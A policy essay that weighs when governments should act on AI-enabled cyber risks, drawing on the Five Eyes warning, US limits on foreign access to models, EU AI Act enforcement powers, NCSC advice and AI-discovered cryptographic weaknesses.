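AI abilities change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Whether it makes sense to wait for better evidence depends on how much slack the response has. For example, a $10 million response might prevent $50 million of damage from a threat that has a 15 percent chance of being real. Acting now would lose $2.5 million on average (0.15 × $50 million − $10 million). Another month of testing might have a 25 percent chance of raising the estimate to 60 percent, and otherwise show that the threat is false. A government that waited, and acted only if the estimate rose, would gain $5 million on average (0.25 × (0.6 × $50 million − $10 million)).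 But if the response has so little slack that a month's delay makes it useless, the better evidence has no value for this decision.

#### The case for waiting

People who want to wait for evidence of real harm can point to the predicted surge in phishing that did not appear in the figures. Real attacks also show what needs protecting. A government that had written rules in spring 2026, based on tests of the best models, might have focused on difficult exploits instead of the weak passwords and insecure settings that most attackers used that autumn.

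Restrictions can have drawbacks that their supporters overlook. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They preferred to make society more resilient and collect better evidence instead.

Waiting is reasonable when the first harms are small and defenders can respond quickly. For example, a company can change its passwords the same day it learns of a break-in elsewhere. Governments and defenders should act before the first harm occurs when defenses take longer to put in place, as with replacing a power station's control system, or when that harm could be as severe as an AI-assisted epidemic.

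#### The case for adaptation

The cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls over time, so keeping that ability away from attackers requires increasingly intrusive controls over who can use computers and software. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that governments should accept that the ability will spread, and should use the time between its first appearance and its wide availability to strengthen defences. She called this period an "adaptation buffer".

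This approach is useful for early warning because defenders no longer need to forecast when an ability will appear once a leading model has it. At that point *R* is zero, and they need to estimate only the access delay and their own response time.

The main weakness is that adaptation may take longer than the delay. Defenders can fix known flaws and change passwords in 4 to 7 months, but they can't replace most old industrial equipment in that time. They have to start slower work like this before the ability exists, so they still need the forecast.

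The time is also less useful to defenders who can't use the best models. In 2025, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that kept up and a large number that didn't. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, wrote in August 2026 of a "limited window" to improve defences. A large bank can do much more in that time than a small clinic with no security staff.

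Adaptation and restriction can work together, as in Project Glasswing. Such restrictions are easier to justify when someone uses the extra time to adapt.

### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," their statement said. AISI traces such warnings to the April results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The agencies were therefore responding to models that already existed, and the main uncertainty was when attackers would get similar ones.

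Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7. If an open-weight equivalent followed 4 to 7 months later, it would arrive between early August and early November, which left the agencies about six weeks to four and a half months. The warning's timing was right, since AI-assisted attacks rose from September, but the attackers did not need anything as capable as Mythos Preview.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* lists the agencies' five recommendations:

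1. Reduce unnecessary access and connections to systems.
2. Fix flaws faster.
3. Deal with old and unsupported systems.
4. Strengthen checks on who can log in.
5. Practise responding to a break-in.

Most of these steps are cheap, easy to adjust and useful against human attackers, so the agencies didn't need precise evidence to recommend them. Old systems are the exception because defenders can seldom replace them within two months, though they can disconnect some of them in that time.

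### The limits on foreign access

Earlier in June, the US government took a much more disruptive step. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos models, citing national security, Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* reports. Anthropic had to disable a version of Mythos, according to CNA. The government later allowed a limited return of the Mythos models, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes.

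The stated reason, "national security," does not identify which test or incident prompted the order, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the evidence justified the restriction. The possible benefit is easier to estimate. Even a perfectly enforced restriction would have kept the ability from most attackers only until an open-weight model caught up, roughly 4 to 7 months after the closed model's release. Rival closed models such as GPT-5.5 could have shortened that time.

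The restriction also affected defenders, because most of the people who protect networks in the other four Five Eyes countries are foreign nationals. Those countries' agencies were urging organisations that same month to use AI for defence. The government could have reduced this harm by exempting vetted defenders, as the companies' own access programmes do. The partial return of access suggests that officials could adjust the order once they decided they could allow some access, which made it less damaging than a permanent ban.

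### The EU's new powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations because such models were spreading quickly and could serve many purposes, not because of any test result.

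The Commission's powers took effect nearly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That left the Commission at most about three months before open-weight models were expected to match the cyber abilities of spring 2026. It could use that time to demand information or safeguards from developers of closed models, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

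If lawmakers had waited for the April results and then taken as long as they did over the AI Act, enforcement would have begun in mid-2031. The evidence available in 2021 was much too weak to justify restricting a particular model, but it was strong enough to start creating the legal authority to do so. Governments can often separate these decisions by passing general powers early and requiring strong, current evidence before anyone uses them. Officials could use broad powers for other purposes, so the law needs to specify what evidence they must show and who can challenge their decisions.

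*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, takes a similar approach to policing. It urges the UK to clarify how its existing investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use these models. Legal guidance costs little, and without it, investigators may lose months during their first serious case.

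### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

On December 1, the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, responded to the results of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argued that AI progress had changed the risks for every organisation. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help. He did not treat the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected network, or that it could evade a capable security team.

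The 4-to-7-month estimate put an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra one to four months away. GPT-6.2 Astra had come out about two weeks before the announcement, so its equivalent would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. These dates could easily be wrong by several months, but they leave little time for anything that requires a new budget.

The access delay starts when a model is released, so some of it had passed before anyone outside the companies and the testers knew the result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra almost three months before AISI published the model's Zero Energy score. Testing and checking results takes time, and a government that waits for a published test should subtract the time since release from its estimate. OpenAI's own classification of Astra as Critical, announced at the start of September, was a less independent warning but gave defenders three more months.

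Haigh's advice included fixing flaws within hours, checking continuously for intruders, keeping tested backups and using passkeys, a safer replacement for passwords. He also told organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that none of the advice was new but said it had become more urgent.

His most expensive recommendation was to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that their owners can't scan, patch or monitor. Until then, owners should assume that an intruder may already be inside. This may mean closing a service that people depend on, which is a major disruption to accept because of a test with no human defenders. But human attackers can also exploit an old system that nobody monitors, so the Zero Energy result is not the only reason to replace it.

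### The cryptography statement

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of that cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind, relies on different problems that should also resist quantum computers.

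The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the government about the weaknesses, and it mentioned the discoveries when the National Security Agency (NSA) called on December 2 for a faster move to those standards.

Both companies had planned to take several more years to change their own systems. They now intend to finish by mid-2027, and to finish the critical ones sooner. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't estimate when a practical attack might appear. The new deadline is only weak evidence of how urgent the companies consider the problem. They have less than seven months, but large technology companies can probably change their systems much faster than a government can, and they may simply want a wide margin.

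The two discoveries are better evidence of how soon others might find the same weaknesses. If two companies found them separately within months of each other, other advanced laboratories can probably find them too. An attacker would not have to wait for an open-weight version of either company's model.

On November 30, Anthropic published a different result that made the situation confusing. It described a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that experts considered the attack very far from practical and advised organisations to keep changing their encryption, because stopping would leave them with older methods that a quantum computer could break more easily. The companies say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to this research.

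One expert recommended hybrid encryption, which combines several methods so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two methods have independent 5 and 10 percent chances of failing within ten years, the chance that both fail is 0.5 percent. Combining methods is a useful precaution when nobody outside a few companies and governments knows which one is weak.

#### Secrets that must last

Stolen data makes the timing harder, because an attacker can copy an encrypted file now and read it years later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA says attackers already collect data for this purpose. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for this problem in the context of quantum computers. If the data must stay secret for a time *S*, the rule for starting becomes:

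*R* + *A* ≤ *T* + *S*

A hospital that needs four years to change its encryption, and must keep records private for ten years after that, needs its current encryption to resist attack for 14 years. The December warning may have come years too late for its records, even if a practical attack is still a decade away.

Delay can also become more expensive if agencies buy equipment in the meantime. From January 1, 2027, new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that some security functions built into hardware are difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An agency that buys such hardware without quantum-resistant methods a month before the deadline may have to replace it or remain vulnerable for years.

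Secrecy about the weaknesses gives defenders time, but it also prevents most of them from setting their own priorities. A hospital can't tell whether to change its encryption next year or replace an unsupported scanner first. It knows the companies that found the weaknesses intend to finish the change by mid-2027, while the US government has given its own agencies until 2030. The hospital can at least list where it uses the older methods and require replaceable encryption in everything it buys, since both steps will be useful whichever date is right.
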